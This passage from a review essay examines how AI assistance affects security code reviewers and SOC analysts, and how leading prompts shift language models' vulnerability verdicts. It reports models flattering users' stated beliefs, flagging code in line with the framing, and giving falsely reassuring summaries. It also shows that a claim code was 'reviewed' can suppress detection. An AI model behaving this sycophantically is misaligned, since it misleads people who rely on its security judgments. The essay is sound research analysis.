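People with the complete review kept looking for other issues and added 5.6 of their own on average, compared with 4.7 for those with GPT-4's review. Both figures are below the 7.7 that unaided reviewers reported, as expected when a list already contains some of what a reviewer would have found. The experiment did not include a review that correctly identified nine serious flaws but missed a tenth. As models improve, security researchers will probably see that kind of review more often than a mixture of minor points like GPT-4's.

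### Directing attention without a model

Reviewers' findings depend heavily on what they are looking for, even when no model is involved. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people, mostly software engineers, a 160-line Java change containing two vulnerabilities. One wrote sensitive user details to an error log, and the other protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

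The researchers gave one group no special instructions and asked the other three to look for security problems. Of those three, one also received a general checklist with 22 items, and another received a shorter checklist with seven items relevant to this change.

Of the 33 people without instructions, one found the logging flaw and seven found the MD5 flaw. The researchers simply asked another 41 people to look for security problems, and 19 of them found the logging flaw and 25 found the MD5 flaw. The abstract reports an eightfold increase in the probability of finding a vulnerability, but eight is the odds ratio. Counting both flaws for each person, the share found was 12% without instructions and 54% across the three groups with instructions, an increase by a factor of about four and a half.

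The checklists brought no significant further improvement. The logging flaw was found by 46% of each group with instructions, with or without a checklist. For the MD5 flaw the shares were 61% with instructions alone, 57% with the long checklist and 68% with the short one. (The paper prints 61% for the short one too, but its own count is 28 of 41.)

Security researchers already look for vulnerabilities, so the 12% figure has little bearing on them. The checklist result may be more relevant, because pointing someone to the right code helps only if they can recognise what is wrong with it. Both checklists had items relevant to the two flaws, yet more than half the people who used a checklist missed the logging flaw. Those who missed the MD5 flaw despite a checklist most often blamed a lack of knowledge, and one had thought MD5 was a good choice.

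Specialists may be better at that. Before the experiment, two security engineers, with five and two years in security, tried the task. They read the code before the checklist and found both flaws. Two people are too few to establish a rate. Among the 150 participants, years of professional development made no significant difference, but those who said they considered vulnerabilities when writing code were more likely to find the logging flaw. This suggests that practice in thinking about security matters more than time in the job.

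A comment on one bug might also distract reviewers from others. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested this with 85 developers, some of whom could see a comment about a bug in the change they were reviewing. The researchers measured whether the developers found another bug of the same kind and a bug of a different kind. They expected the comment to help with the first and distract from the second.

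Across two versions of the task, the comment had no detectable effect on whether reviewers found three of the four bugs. Reviewers who saw the comment were much more likely to find the fourth, a missing check that a value passed to a function exists. Developers do not normally look for that kind of bug, so the comment worked as a reminder. The team found no sign that it distracted anyone.

This result need not conflict with the warning from Tufano and colleagues that a model's review makes people overlook other parts of the code, because the two experiments measured different things. Tufano and colleagues observed a narrowing in the lines people commented on. Neither experiment detected a reduction in the number of faults found. The material also differed, since a single remark from a colleague does not suggest that anyone has checked the rest of the change, whereas a list of nine comments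 on a whole program may well do so.

The order in which reviewers read files also matters. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 practitioners and students were more likely to find a bug when the file containing it came early in the review. A model's list could have a similar effect by affecting which code a reviewer reads while still fresh.

### Patches labelled as coming from a security tool

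None of these experiments shows whether reviewers treat a comment differently because a machine wrote it. Tufano and colleagues could have tested this by giving their complete review to another group and saying a colleague wrote it.

In *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) changed what reviewers believed about where patches came from without changing the code. They showed 72 master's students in computer science patches that automatic repair tools had produced for seven known vulnerabilities, and asked which they would adopt. At first they described all the tools as general-purpose. They then told the students that some of the patches came from a tool designed for security, which was true for one group and false for the other, and let them reconsider.

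After hearing this, students switched to the supposed security tool's patches significantly more often, whether or not the patches were correct. The team did not have enough evidence to say whether a false label had a different effect from a true one. The code had not changed, so this is fairly direct evidence that a claim about a tool can change a reviewer's decision.

Some of the switching may have been reasonable, since someone who cannot decide between two patches might sensibly prefer the one from a specialised tool if such tools are usually better. But the label deserves only as much weight as the tool's record justifies, and Papotti and colleagues cite an evaluation in which only four of ten plausible patches from one security repair tool were correct. The invitation to reconsider may also have encouraged students to switch, because it implied that the new information should matter.

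The students were better at recognising wrong patches as wrong than correct patches as correct. A general readiness to reject patches would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't establish that they were good at spotting bad ones. They had also never used the tools they were judging. A vulnerability researcher who has seen many bad patches may care less about a label, or may have learned to trust a particular tool. Papotti and colleagues recount a 2019 experiment by Ryan and colleagues in which inexperienced developers found automatic repairs more trustworthy than human ones, but experienced and inexperienced developers did not differ significantly in their intention to trust the repair program.

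### Anchoring while writing code

Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, looked for biases in ordinary programming. They watched seven students and seven professional developers for an hour each. Participants chose their own projects and models and thought aloud as they worked. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing code or writing a prompt, and judged whether each fitted any of 15 categories of bias they had drawn up with a cognitive psychologist.

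They classed 983 actions (48.8%) as biased. The share was 56.4% among the 808 actions that involved a model and 43.7% among the rest. The abstract wrongly gives 56.4% as the share of biased actions that involved a model; the correct figure is 46.4%.

These percentages depend on the researchers' judgement of why someone did something, and there was no correct answer to check that judgement against. The researchers could see which actions involved a model, and this may have influenced what they called biased. Developers might also turn to a model for tasks where they would have taken shortcuts anyway.

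Zhou and colleagues also recorded which actions the developers later undid or discarded, which gives a partial check on the bias labels. Developers reversed 29.8% of the model-related actions classed as biased. The team's totals imply that they also reversed about 29% of the others, so the label hardly predicted whether developers would reverse an action.

Fixation, the category that includes anchoring, was an exception. Developers reversed 33 of the 76 model-related actions in that category (43.4%). For example, one participant pasted in the model's code for reading a file and got an error. She blamed the programming environment and kept copying the same code into new cells until she realised that the file path was wrong. Anchoring could also lead developers to reject correct answers. After one faulty answer, another participant dismissed a later, correct one because he thought the model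 was repeating itself.

The category that includes automation bias covered 102 model-related actions, and developers reversed only 22 of them. Developers reverse only the mistakes they notice, and they would not usually notice a missing length check within an hour if the code otherwise worked. The team describes reversals as a lower bound on the damage, though most of the suggestions may have been good.

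### Seeing the review first or on request

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before seeing the model's review, but they did not test this order. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) made a related comparison at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. They did so partly in response to the concern that highlighted lines make reviewers miss others.

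Ten employees, one of them a security engineer, each reviewed two proposed changes of similar size. For one change, the model provided a summary and possible concerns before they started. For the other, they read the code as usual and could ask the model questions. The researchers alternated which change was reviewed in which way.

Participants generally preferred to have the model's review first, particularly for large changes and unfamiliar code. The researchers interviewed and observed participants but did not measure how many faults they found, so the experiment cannot show which arrangement made reviews more accurate. The two arrangements also differed in more than timing, because the researchers encouraged people in the second to ask specific questions instead of requesting an overall summary.

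The preference is understandable, since an overview is most useful to someone who does not know the code, but that person is also least able to notice what it leaves out. Six of the ten participants came from teams that did not own the code, which makes their position closer to that of most vulnerability researchers, who usually examine other people's software.

An experimenter could test the effect of timing alone by varying only when people see an incomplete review and counting how many of the omitted faults they find. Researchers have tested in other professions whether committing to an answer before seeing advice helps, but none of these code-review experiments tested this.

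Until someone runs that test, reading the code before the model's review seems better for a researcher who wants to know whether the code is safe. Tufano and colleagues concede that their recommended order would save no time, but starting from the model's review saved none in their experiment either. The case for reading the code first is weaker when a researcher only wants to know what a function does, since the reverse engineers who asked a model as soon as they saw a function did well.

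## Security operations analysts and confidently worded advice

A security operations centre (SOC) watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its software raises an alert for suspicious activity, such as one account logging in from two distant countries within an hour. A junior analyst closes each alert as harmless or escalates it. More senior colleagues investigate the escalated alerts, contain any attack and write up the incident for managers, auditors and lawyers.

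Analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and only a negligible fraction are real compromises, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). Vulnerability research is much slower. Participants in the experiment by Basque and colleagues averaged more than an hour on each small program. An analyst with minutes for an alert can't check everything a model says about it, and has good reason to expect the alert is harmless.

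Real attacks are rare, which also makes it hard to learn when to trust a tool. If two alerts in a thousand are real, a tool that calls every alert harmless is right 99.8% of the time. An analyst could watch it for a week and notice almost no mistakes, because a missed attack may be discovered months later or never. Vulnerability researchers who check models' findings in bulk now face some of the same pressure, though most of the findings they see are real.

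### Two groups of students

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, ran two focus groups of master's students with a background in security. Eleven students worked without a model, and ten could use any model. Both groups did the same six tasks (two easy, two medium and two hard) on topics from a standard certification exam. They had to recognise phishing emails, rank passwords by strength, respond to suspicious logins and log entries, and choose defences against different kinds of attack.

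The aided group did better on the easy tasks. The largest gap was on a legitimate email, which 88% of the aided group and 18% of the unaided group identified correctly. Elsewhere the paper gives 64% as the unaided group's lowest score on these questions, so the two figures cannot both be right. The aided students also ranked the passwords more like the researchers did, although the researchers' ranking is open to dispute where it puts one random-looking 12-character password above another.

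On the medium tasks, students rated security policies and responses to an incident. The aided group gave more similar ratings, which the team treats as a benefit. But people who consult similar models will tend to agree whether or not the models are right.

On the hard tasks, the aided group made some mistakes that look like the result of bad advice. They often chose redundancy (keeping spare systems) as a defence against previously unknown exploits and long-running targeted intrusions, where it helps little. Several also missed a question whose answer was to share threat intelligence. Pekaric and colleagues suspect that the models' answers misled the students, but don't report those answers. A student may have followed a wrong suggestion, misread a correct one or answered without consulting a model.

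The team also argues that models help resilient people more. Resilience here means the capacity to bounce back from stress, which the team measured by having each participant rate six statements from 1 to 5. It is a general trait, not a measure of security skill or scepticism about machines. Resilience correlated very strongly with accuracy in the aided group (r = 0.86) and less strongly in the unaided group (r = 0.49, not significant).

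These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Total scores could range from 6 to 30, but the standard deviation in the aided group was only 0.88, so the ten students were nearly identical on the trait that supposedly separated them. If the true correlations were equal, the correlations measured in groups this small would still differ by that much about 14% of the time. On the hard tasks, where over-reliance supposedly did harm, the aided group's correlation was only 0.26.

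Each condition had only one group, so any other difference between the groups could be mistaken for an effect of the model. The aided students were four and a half years younger on average, and people in a focus group can influence one another. The gap on the legitimate email is large enough to make it plausible that models help students with such emails. The errors on the hard tasks came from a handful of students, and they are a reason to run a larger experiment that records the model's advice.

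### Definite answers

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) recorded the advice that chat assistants gave to 34 people judging whether emails were phishing and 24 people judging whether network traffic samples showed an intrusion. The first group ranged from computer scientists to administrators. Everyone in the second group was studying or researching cybersecurity, but none worked as an analyst. Participants judged some items alone and others with an assistant, using Llama 2 for the emails and GPT-4 for the traffic. In pilot sessions, overly agreeable assistants had tended to bias people's decisions, so the team instructed both assistants to reason independently of the user.

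With the assistant, people caught 75% of intrusions, up from 59% without it, and 94% of phishing emails, up from 91%. In the intrusion task, everyone worked alone first, so practice may account for some of the gain.

The team then classified the assistant's answers by how definite they sounded. About half of the answers about emails were definite, such as a flat statement that the email was phishing. Participants were more likely to follow definite answers, with odds about 4.8 times as high (logistic regression coefficient 1.57, p = 0.026). For example, if 50% of people followed a hedged answer, 83% would follow a definite one.

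That is a large effect, but the team observed the assistant's tone rather than controlling it. The assistant may have sounded most confident about the most obvious emails, where people would have reached the same verdict without it. Also, 12% of its answers were inconclusive and gave people no verdict to follow. If the regression counted these as hedged advice that people ignored, it overstates the effect of tone. A cleaner test would give people the same verdict on the same email in two wordings.

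There is less evidence that explanation style influenced trust, although the abstract says it did. Because 98% of the answers about emails pointed to specific parts of the email, there were almost no unexplained answers for comparison. The claim rests mainly on participants' comments, such as one person's remark that hearing the points for and against had made them more confident.

The team also counted how people responded when their own first answer and the assistant's differed:

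| First answer and response | Emails | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then switched to correct advice | 14 | 14 |
| Wrong, and ignored correct advice | 8 | 6 |
| Right, then switched to wrong advice | 3 | 5 |

People whose first answer was wrong accepted the correction in 28 of 42 cases. The paper does not report how many people started with the right answer and then received wrong advice, but its other figures give a rough upper limit. The assistant was wrong in 13% of the 48 traffic sessions, or about six. If five people switched from right to wrong in those sessions, the assistant misled nearly everyone it could have misled about the traffic. For emails, about 12 of its 138 answers were wrong, and only three people switched from right to wrong.

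Tariq and colleagues infer from a questionnaire that people are less likely to defer blindly on complex tasks, but these counts suggest the opposite. People seem to have resisted wrong advice better on emails, which everybody reads, than on network traffic, which none of them had analysed before. Familiarity may protect people, but this comparison rests on very few cases and the two tasks used different assistants.

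### Whether analysts would be harder to mislead

Studies of students and volunteers may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of automation bias came mostly from online workers judging matters in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Of the seven studies in which experts did something close to their real job, three found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found none. The survey's explanation is that people do not bother to review a recommendation properly when they have no incentive to.

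Analysts have an incentive to check an AI's advice but often lack the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with a machine's suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An analyst with a queue of alerts is in a similar position, because disputing the model's verdict requires an investigation, which is more work than closing the alert with one click.

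A longer explanation might help by giving the analyst something to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of models that audit code, reviews earlier research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. Both situations occur in a SOC. If a model explains what an unfamiliar command does, the analyst can look the command up, but if it explains that a strange login is harmless because the employee is travelling, the analyst has to find out where the employee is, which is most of the original task. The false assurance about `copy_name` is somewhere in between, because a researcher has to read the caller to check it.

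Fluency may itself be a problem. The same review cites research on office tasks in which people who got fluent help from a model came away with a strong sense of understanding but learned the least. This shows that feeling well informed is poor evidence of understanding. The research measured learning, so it does not show that fluent advice makes decisions worse.

### Analysts correcting a model's drafts

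The most direct evidence about working analysts comes from Google, where Kramer, Rosique and colleagues recruited 18 analysts, 12 of whom had at least ten years' experience, for *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (2025). The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, summarise the case files from 50 past incidents.

Fifteen analysts first compared the model's summaries with those colleagues had written at the time. They preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons, and noted factual errors in the model's summary in 42% and missing details in 35%. One summary implied that malware had been blocked before it ran, when its first stage had run. An executive who read that would have been falsely reassured. The analysts did not know which summary was which, and one complained of apparent hallucinations in a summary a colleague had written.

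Experienced analysts noticed many false statements when they had the case file open and their task was to judge quality. The researchers could not tell how many the analysts missed, because they had not planted the errors and had no list of them to check against.

In the next part, analysts wrote some summaries from scratch and produced others by editing the model's draft. They typically changed 27% of a draft, but left about a quarter of the drafts almost untouched. This was not necessarily careless, since they reported finding no factual errors in 36% of the drafts. The team did not count the errors that remained after editing, so it is unclear whether the analysts relied on the drafts too much. Editing took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

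Five of the analysts thought they wrote better summaries with the model, five thought they wrote better ones without it, and three saw no difference. Two other analysts preferred the edited summaries to the originals in 77% of 150 comparisons. Kramer and colleagues suggest that the model's errors may have been rarer or milder than the writers feared, in which case the writers distrusted it too much.

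There are other explanations. The original writers may have been under more time pressure, as the team acknowledges, so a fairer comparison would have used the summaries that participants wrote from scratch in the same experiment. The edited summaries were also about 30% longer than the originals. Much of the added text was probably useful, because analysts had often said that even the unedited drafts included details missing from the human summary. But a reader can see at once that a summary is fuller and better written, while finding a false sentence in it requires checking the case file.

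One participant wrote summaries by hand because it made them step back and check that the investigation had answered its original questions and that everything fitted together. The reverse engineers who named functions themselves may have benefited similarly. An analyst who edits a good draft could lose that check without making any visible mistake.

### What analysts say they check

Security staff describe themselves as cautious. For *Navigating Autonomy* (2024), Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 experts, most of them heads of security, around the end of 2023. One expert's rule was “never trust, and verify”. Many said they would start a tool on minor tasks, watch how it performed and relax their supervision as it proved reliable. This is sensible for work where mistakes are soon visible, but in alert sorting, a tool that calls everything harmless could seem reliable. These were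 mostly statements of intent, because few of the experts' daily tasks involved AI yet.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. Interviewees were happy to have models write reports and summarise threat news, but most rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analysing incidents. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because it had no information about the company's schedule. As practitioners handed more work to models, their concern shifted from false alarms to attacks they might miss by relying on the models too much.

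Some of the same people described using models where they were least able to check the answer. One had a model interpret logs from a wireless controller they had never worked with. A head of security valued a tool that wrote database searches because using it required no technical knowledge. Thurner and colleagues warn that interviewees may have overstated how thoroughly they check a model's output.

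Analysts may be franker in anonymous posts. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 Reddit posts about models in security operations, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 58 posts that gave an opinion on reliability, 55 were negative, while 54 of the 64 on efficiency were positive. One self-described senior analyst advised colleagues to trust but verify, and reported that sorting an alert now took less than two minutes, down from about 45. Two minutes may be enough if the tool lays out its evidence well, but it leaves little time to verify. Another poster's team let a model assess frequent, low-impact alerts and saw only the outliers, so nobody there would look at a real attack that the model wrongly treated as routine.

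Nath and colleagues could not verify who the posters were, but the posts about actual use mostly fit the stated caution. Of these posts, 54% were about scripts, search queries and reports, and 18% were about sorting alerts and responding to incidents. An analyst can test a script or reread a report before anyone relies on it.

Usage logs are better evidence than interviews or posts. Singh and colleagues collected 3,090 queries from 45 working analysts over ten months, according to *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026). That is about seven queries per analyst per month, very few for people who handle alerts all day. The analysts mostly asked for help with interpreting technical data and improving their writing, and made the decisions themselves. Thurner and colleagues report that about 31% of the queries were about understanding commands. The analysts were using the model much like a reference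 book, but the logs can't show whether they believed its answers.

### Distrusting too much

Caution also has drawbacks. Roch and colleagues point out that people who approve every action by hand lose much of the benefit of automation and may react too slowly. One of their interviewees said that ransomware, which locks an organisation's files and demands payment, can spread less than an hour after the first infection. However, a Reddit poster reported spending nearly four times as much effort on correcting a model as on dealing with incidents, so that team was right to distrust the tool.

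Tariq and colleagues counted 14 people who ignored correct advice and eight who gave up a right answer for a wrong one, and the same people can make both mistakes. These counts exaggerate distrust relative to over-trust, because the assistants gave correct advice far more often than wrong advice. People rejected a third of the corrections they needed, while those judging network traffic probably accepted most of the wrong advice that could have misled them.

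None of these studies measured how often working analysts accept wrong advice or reject correct advice, but a SOC could do so itself. Kramer and colleagues propose that analysts regularly review a sample of the summaries written with a model's help. A SOC could do the same with alerts by having a second analyst investigate a random sample of those the model labelled harmless, without seeing its verdict. Because real attacks are rare, the sample would have to be large or include old alerts whose outcome is already known. The SOC could then count the attacks analysts missed by agreeing with the model and the correct verdicts they overruled.

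## Models told in advance whether code is safe

People who ask a model for a second opinion often reveal the answer they expect, as in "I think this is fine, can you check?" or "find the bug in this function". Researchers have measured the effect of such wording by giving models the same code many times and changing only the words around it. These tests show how reliable the models' answers are under such wording, but not whether the answers would mislead an expert, because no security researchers took part.

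### Five ways to ask about a file

*Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones from open-source projects. The median file had about 700 lines, and the median patch changed five. The flaws in the C files let a program read or write past the end of a buffer. Those in the web files were either cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker's script run in other people's browsers, or SQL injection, which lets an attacker's input change a database query.

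Four models judged every file five times, each time with a different prompt. In the neutral prompt, the user requested a review of potential vulnerabilities. In two others, the user suggested that there was a bug, either mildly ("I think there might be a security issue") or by stating that the code had a particular type of flaw and asking where it was. In the last two, the user suggested that there was no bug, either by saying they believed the code was secure and asking the model to verify this, or, more strongly, by stating that the code had been reviewed and was free of a particular type of flaw and asking for confirmation.

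| Share of files flagged | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerable files** | | | | |
| Neutral | 97.2% | 68.4% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| User believes it is secure | 74.1% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Reviewed and free of this flaw | 3.6% | 8.5% | 79.4% | 53.8% |
| **Patched files** | | | | |
| Neutral | 96.8% | 68.4% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| User suspects an issue | 97.6% | 43.2% | 90.7% | 96.4% |
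| Has this flaw | 97.6% | 82.0% | 96.0% | 97.6% |

Calling code bug-free reduced detection by 16–93 percentage points, as the introduction states. The abstract gives the range as percentages, but the counts show that percentage points are correct. GPT-4o-mini went from flagging 240 vulnerable files to nine, a fall of 93.5 points, and Gemini went from 236 to 196, a fall of 16.2 points. As a share of the files each model had flagged before, the falls range from 17% to 96%.

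These effects are large, but the neutral rows show a more basic problem. GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files and 96.8% of the patched ones, and Claude flagged 68.4% of both. A flag from either model is therefore almost no evidence that a file contains the known flaw. Some of the flags on patched files may have been right, since a long file can contain other vulnerabilities. But when the team examined 160 of these flags, it found that models had flagged risky functions such as `memcpy` without considering the checks around them, or had assumed that every variable held an attacker's input.

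The percentages are a poor guide to what a 2026 model would do. All four models were at least a year old when the paper appeared in March 2026, and the team chose them partly because they were cheap enough to review code in bulk.

### What the models stopped reporting

The team also checked by hand whether each flag on a vulnerable file pointed to the known flaw. Telling the models that the code was free of the flaw reduced GPT-4o-mini's correct identifications from 77 to eight and Claude's from 49 to 13. DeepSeek flagged 106 fewer vulnerable files, but its correct identifications fell only from 81 to 72. Gemini's fell from 100 to 91. The paper reports the DeepSeek and Gemini decreases in correct identifications as highly significant (p < 0.001), but the test it names gives a p-value of about 0.4 for each.

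So most of the problems DeepSeek stopped reporting were not the known flaw. One likely reason is that the strong prompt changed the question as well as the expectation. The neutral prompt asked about any potential vulnerability, while the strong prompt named one type. A model that had flagged something else could now correctly confirm that the file had no SQL injection flaw. A larger share of the remaining flags were correct, which Mitropoulos and colleagues call a "precision paradox", but a narrower question could produce the same result.

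They also conclude that telling a model code is safe affects it far more than telling it the code is vulnerable, by a factor of up to 114. That factor compares the fall in detection with the rise in false positives, but false positives can barely increase when a model already flags 96.8% of patched files. The team also says that GPT-4o-mini found 29 more vulnerabilities when told of a bug and missed 231 when told there was none. These numbers can't measure the same thing, because the model left only seven vulnerable files unflagged under the neutral prompt. The 29 must be additional correct identifications, and correct identifications fell by 69 when the model was told there was no bug. The loss is still larger than the gain, but by a much smaller margin.

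According to the abstract, injection flaws (including cross-site scripting) are more susceptible than memory flaws. The evidence is a table of "true positive rates" that mostly rise when models are told the code is safe, although every model found fewer real flaws under that prompt. The table seems to show precision, the share of flags that are correct, and the paper doesn't give detection or false-positive rates for each type. Its other evidence suggests that memory flaws are more susceptible. Under the strong reassuring prompt, all four models missed the flaws in the same 34 files, which included 23 of the 99 files with memory flaws and 11 of the 148 with injection flaws. The missed flaws were often subtle, such as a comparison that used `>` where it needed `>=`. The check in the caller of `copy_name` is a similar mistake, because it exists but tests the wrong thing.

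### A stated belief and a claim about the code

The team calls this effect confirmation bias. Whether it is also sycophancy depends on the prompt, because only the mild prompts state what the user believes. "This code has been reviewed" is a claim about the code's history, and a model may give it weight for the same reason a person would.

Under the mild reassuring prompt, Claude's detection rate fell by 54 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 23, while Gemini's and DeepSeek's fell by less than two. Claude's drop is hard to interpret. When the user suspected an issue, Claude flagged 43.2% of patched files, down from 68.4% under the neutral prompt, although agreeing with the user would have meant flagging more. Both mild prompts begin with the user's opinion and end with a polite request, and that style may have made Claude less inclined to flag anything. The paper doesn't report how the models treated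 vulnerable files when the user suspected an issue, or patched files when the user believed they were secure. Without those figures, there is no way to tell how much of Claude's drop came from the user's belief that the code was secure rather than from the prompt's style.

### Changing the author, the task and the earlier verdict

Shahriar and colleagues tested eight newer models on smaller pieces of code and measured detection and false positives for every wording. Their main test used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 safe counterparts. They also tested vulnerable functions in Java and Python.

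The study varied the prompt in three ways. Some prompts attributed the function either to a principal security engineer who had worked at Google's Project Zero, a well-known team of vulnerability researchers, or to a newly hired junior developer. In others, the model was asked either to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations of them. Others included a statement that an automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable. Each variation also had a second wording. No prompt gave the user's own opinion, so the study tests framing and anchoring in models and bears on sycophancy only indirectly.

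The table shows how many percentage points the detection rate and the false-positive rate changed when the prompt went from reassuring to alarming.

| Detection / false positives | Junior developer instead of security engineer | Find violations instead of verifying compliance | Marked vulnerable instead of safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 | +13 / +13 | +15 / +11 | +9 / +9 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | +18 / +18 | +30 / +26 | +41 / +45 |
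| DeepSeek V3.1 | +17 / +16 | +22 / +20 | +25 / +20 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +22 / +23 | +30 / +30 | +28 / +24 |
| Mistral 3 | +24 / +25 | +26 / +15 | −9 / −14 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4 / −6 | +11 / +14 | −9 / −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 / −2 | +17 / +23 | +28 / +32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 / +3 | +6 / +8 | +4 / +5 |

Changing how the prompt described the task shifted every model's results in the expected direction, in all three programming languages. The other two variations had less predictable effects. GPT 5.2 flagged less code when told that an analysis had found it vulnerable, and slightly more when told that an expert had written it. Naming either author raised Claude's detection rate from 73% to more than 80%, and it seems not to matter which author was named. A user who knows that wording matters still can't reliably correct for it, because the correction differs between models.

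Prompts that sound harmless can also make models miss vulnerabilities. Telling the model that correctly identifying safe code avoids delays from false alarms lowered detection by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt, even though this gives no information about the function under review. A warning that missed vulnerabilities can lead to a breach barely changed detection, perhaps because a request to review code already implies that risk.

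The type of flaw also mattered. The team put flaws that a model can recognise from a familiar pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice, in one group. The other group held flaws that require the model to reason about what the program does, such as a division by zero that happens only with certain input. Changing the author moved detection by about 17 points for flaws that require reasoning and nine for those with a familiar pattern. This is worrying for experts, who presumably need a second opinion most on flaws that are hard to see. However, the team classified only 14 types of flaw, and some had few examples.

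### Why precision stayed flat

The two numbers in each cell of the table are nearly always close. Across all the C and C++ comparisons, a one-point rise in detection came with a 0.99-point rise in false positives. The alarming prompts made models more likely to call any function vulnerable, whether or not it was.

With equal numbers of vulnerable and sound functions, precision (the share of flags that are correct) equals

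precision = detection rate / (detection rate + false-positive rate)

If a model flags vulnerable and sound functions at the same rate, its precision is 50%, whether it flags a tenth of them or nearly all. Most models had nearly equal rates when asked neutrally. LLaMA 4, for example, flagged 91.3% of vulnerable functions and 90.8% of sound ones, for a precision of 50.1%. Moving both rates together could therefore hardly change precision. It mostly stayed between 49% and 55%, with a few exceptions when the prompts were reassuring.

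Flat precision also explains why models so often changed a verdict without finding the real flaw. When the prompt named an expert author, GPT 5.2 correctly changed its verdict on nine vulnerable functions from safe to vulnerable. It identified the actual flaw in two, was partly right about two more, and was wrong about five. In one of the five, a file with duplicate names could crash the program, but GPT 5.2 reported a dangling pointer (a reference to memory that is no longer valid) that did not exist. The usual scoring counts this as a successful detection. A researcher who followed the explanation would look in the wrong place, find nothing, and perhaps conclude that the function was safe.

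The set-up probably made the models look worse than they are. They saw one function at a time, had to answer in a fixed format without first writing out their reasoning, and had ten words to explain the verdict. By contrast, the systems used in the large vulnerability hunts of 2026 can search a whole program and often run it.

Shahriar and colleagues consider whether the models were using the context sensibly. A junior developer's code may deserve closer inspection, which would find more flaws. The researchers reply, correctly, that closer inspection would not produce more false alarms. But a sensible reviewer who could not tell from the code alone whether a function was safe would also flag more of the junior's functions, both sound and vulnerable, because more of them are likely to be vulnerable. The results can't rule this out when the context is the code's author or an earlier verdict.

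It hardly matters to the researcher, though, which explanation is right. A researcher who tells the model that a trusted colleague wrote the code already knows that this makes a bug less likely. If the model answers "safe" for the same reason, its answer adds no new evidence, and the researcher may count the same information twice.

### What a "yes" is worth

One can calculate how much a model's answer should change a researcher's mind. For a "yes, this is vulnerable", the rule is

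odds after = odds before × (rate of "yes" on vulnerable code / rate of "yes" on sound code)

Suppose a researcher thinks a function has a 10% chance of having a bug, which is odds of 1 to 9. Shahriar and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek V3.1 on C and C++ then give the following results.

| Prompt | "Yes" on vulnerable code | "Yes" on sound code | Ratio | Chance of a bug after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
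| Is it safe or vulnerable? | 32.6% | 27.9% | 1.17 | 11.5% |
| Identify potential violations | 64.9% | 64.3% | 1.01 | 10.1% |

For the neutral question, the odds become 1/9 × 1.17 = 0.13, or a probability of 0.13 / 1.13 = 11.5%. The researcher learns almost nothing from the answer to the leading question, even though the model was twice as likely to flag a vulnerable function.

If someone has a thousand functions to check and 100 are vulnerable, then at the same rates a model asked the neutral question would flag 33 of the vulnerable functions and 251 sound ones. Asked the leading question, it would flag 65 vulnerable functions and 578 sound ones. That adds 32 vulnerable functions and 327 false alarms, which is no better than picking the extra functions at random.

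An answer of "safe" is equally weak evidence. After a neutral question, it lowers the chance of a bug from 10% to 9.4%. If the prompt adds that identifying safe code avoids delays, the same answer lowers it to 9.6%. In the invented example at the start, a stated belief reduced the justified confidence much more, from 75% to 53%, because that model was good at telling safe code from vulnerable code when asked neutrally. DeepSeek is poor at this even when asked neutrally, so leading questions make its answers only slightly less informative.

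This calculation is harsher than most real cases would be, because the sound functions were counterparts of the vulnerable ones and a model had to notice a small difference. Ordinary sound code is probably easier to recognize as safe. But researchers often do ask about small differences, such as whether an existing length check is the right one. The gap between 32.6% and 27.9% could also be due to chance, so even the neutral answer may not have helped to tell whether the code was safe.

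The rule also implies that a model's disagreement can be stronger evidence than its agreement. After the remark about avoiding delays, LLaMA 3.3 flagged 46 of the 435 vulnerable functions and 30 of the sound ones. The ratio is 1.53, so a "yes" raises a 10% chance that a function is vulnerable to 14.5%, compared with 10.5% after a neutral question. GPT-4o-mini flagged nine files that it had been told were free of a flaw, and it correctly identified the flaw in eight of them. A researcher who tells a model that code is safe and gets a flag anyway should take the flag seriously. Reassuring a model on purpose would still be a bad way to find bugs, because both models missed nearly all of them.

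### Examples chosen to fit a belief

A model can mislead someone using only true statements if its examples are selected to fit what that person already believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) works out how this would affect a person who reasons perfectly.

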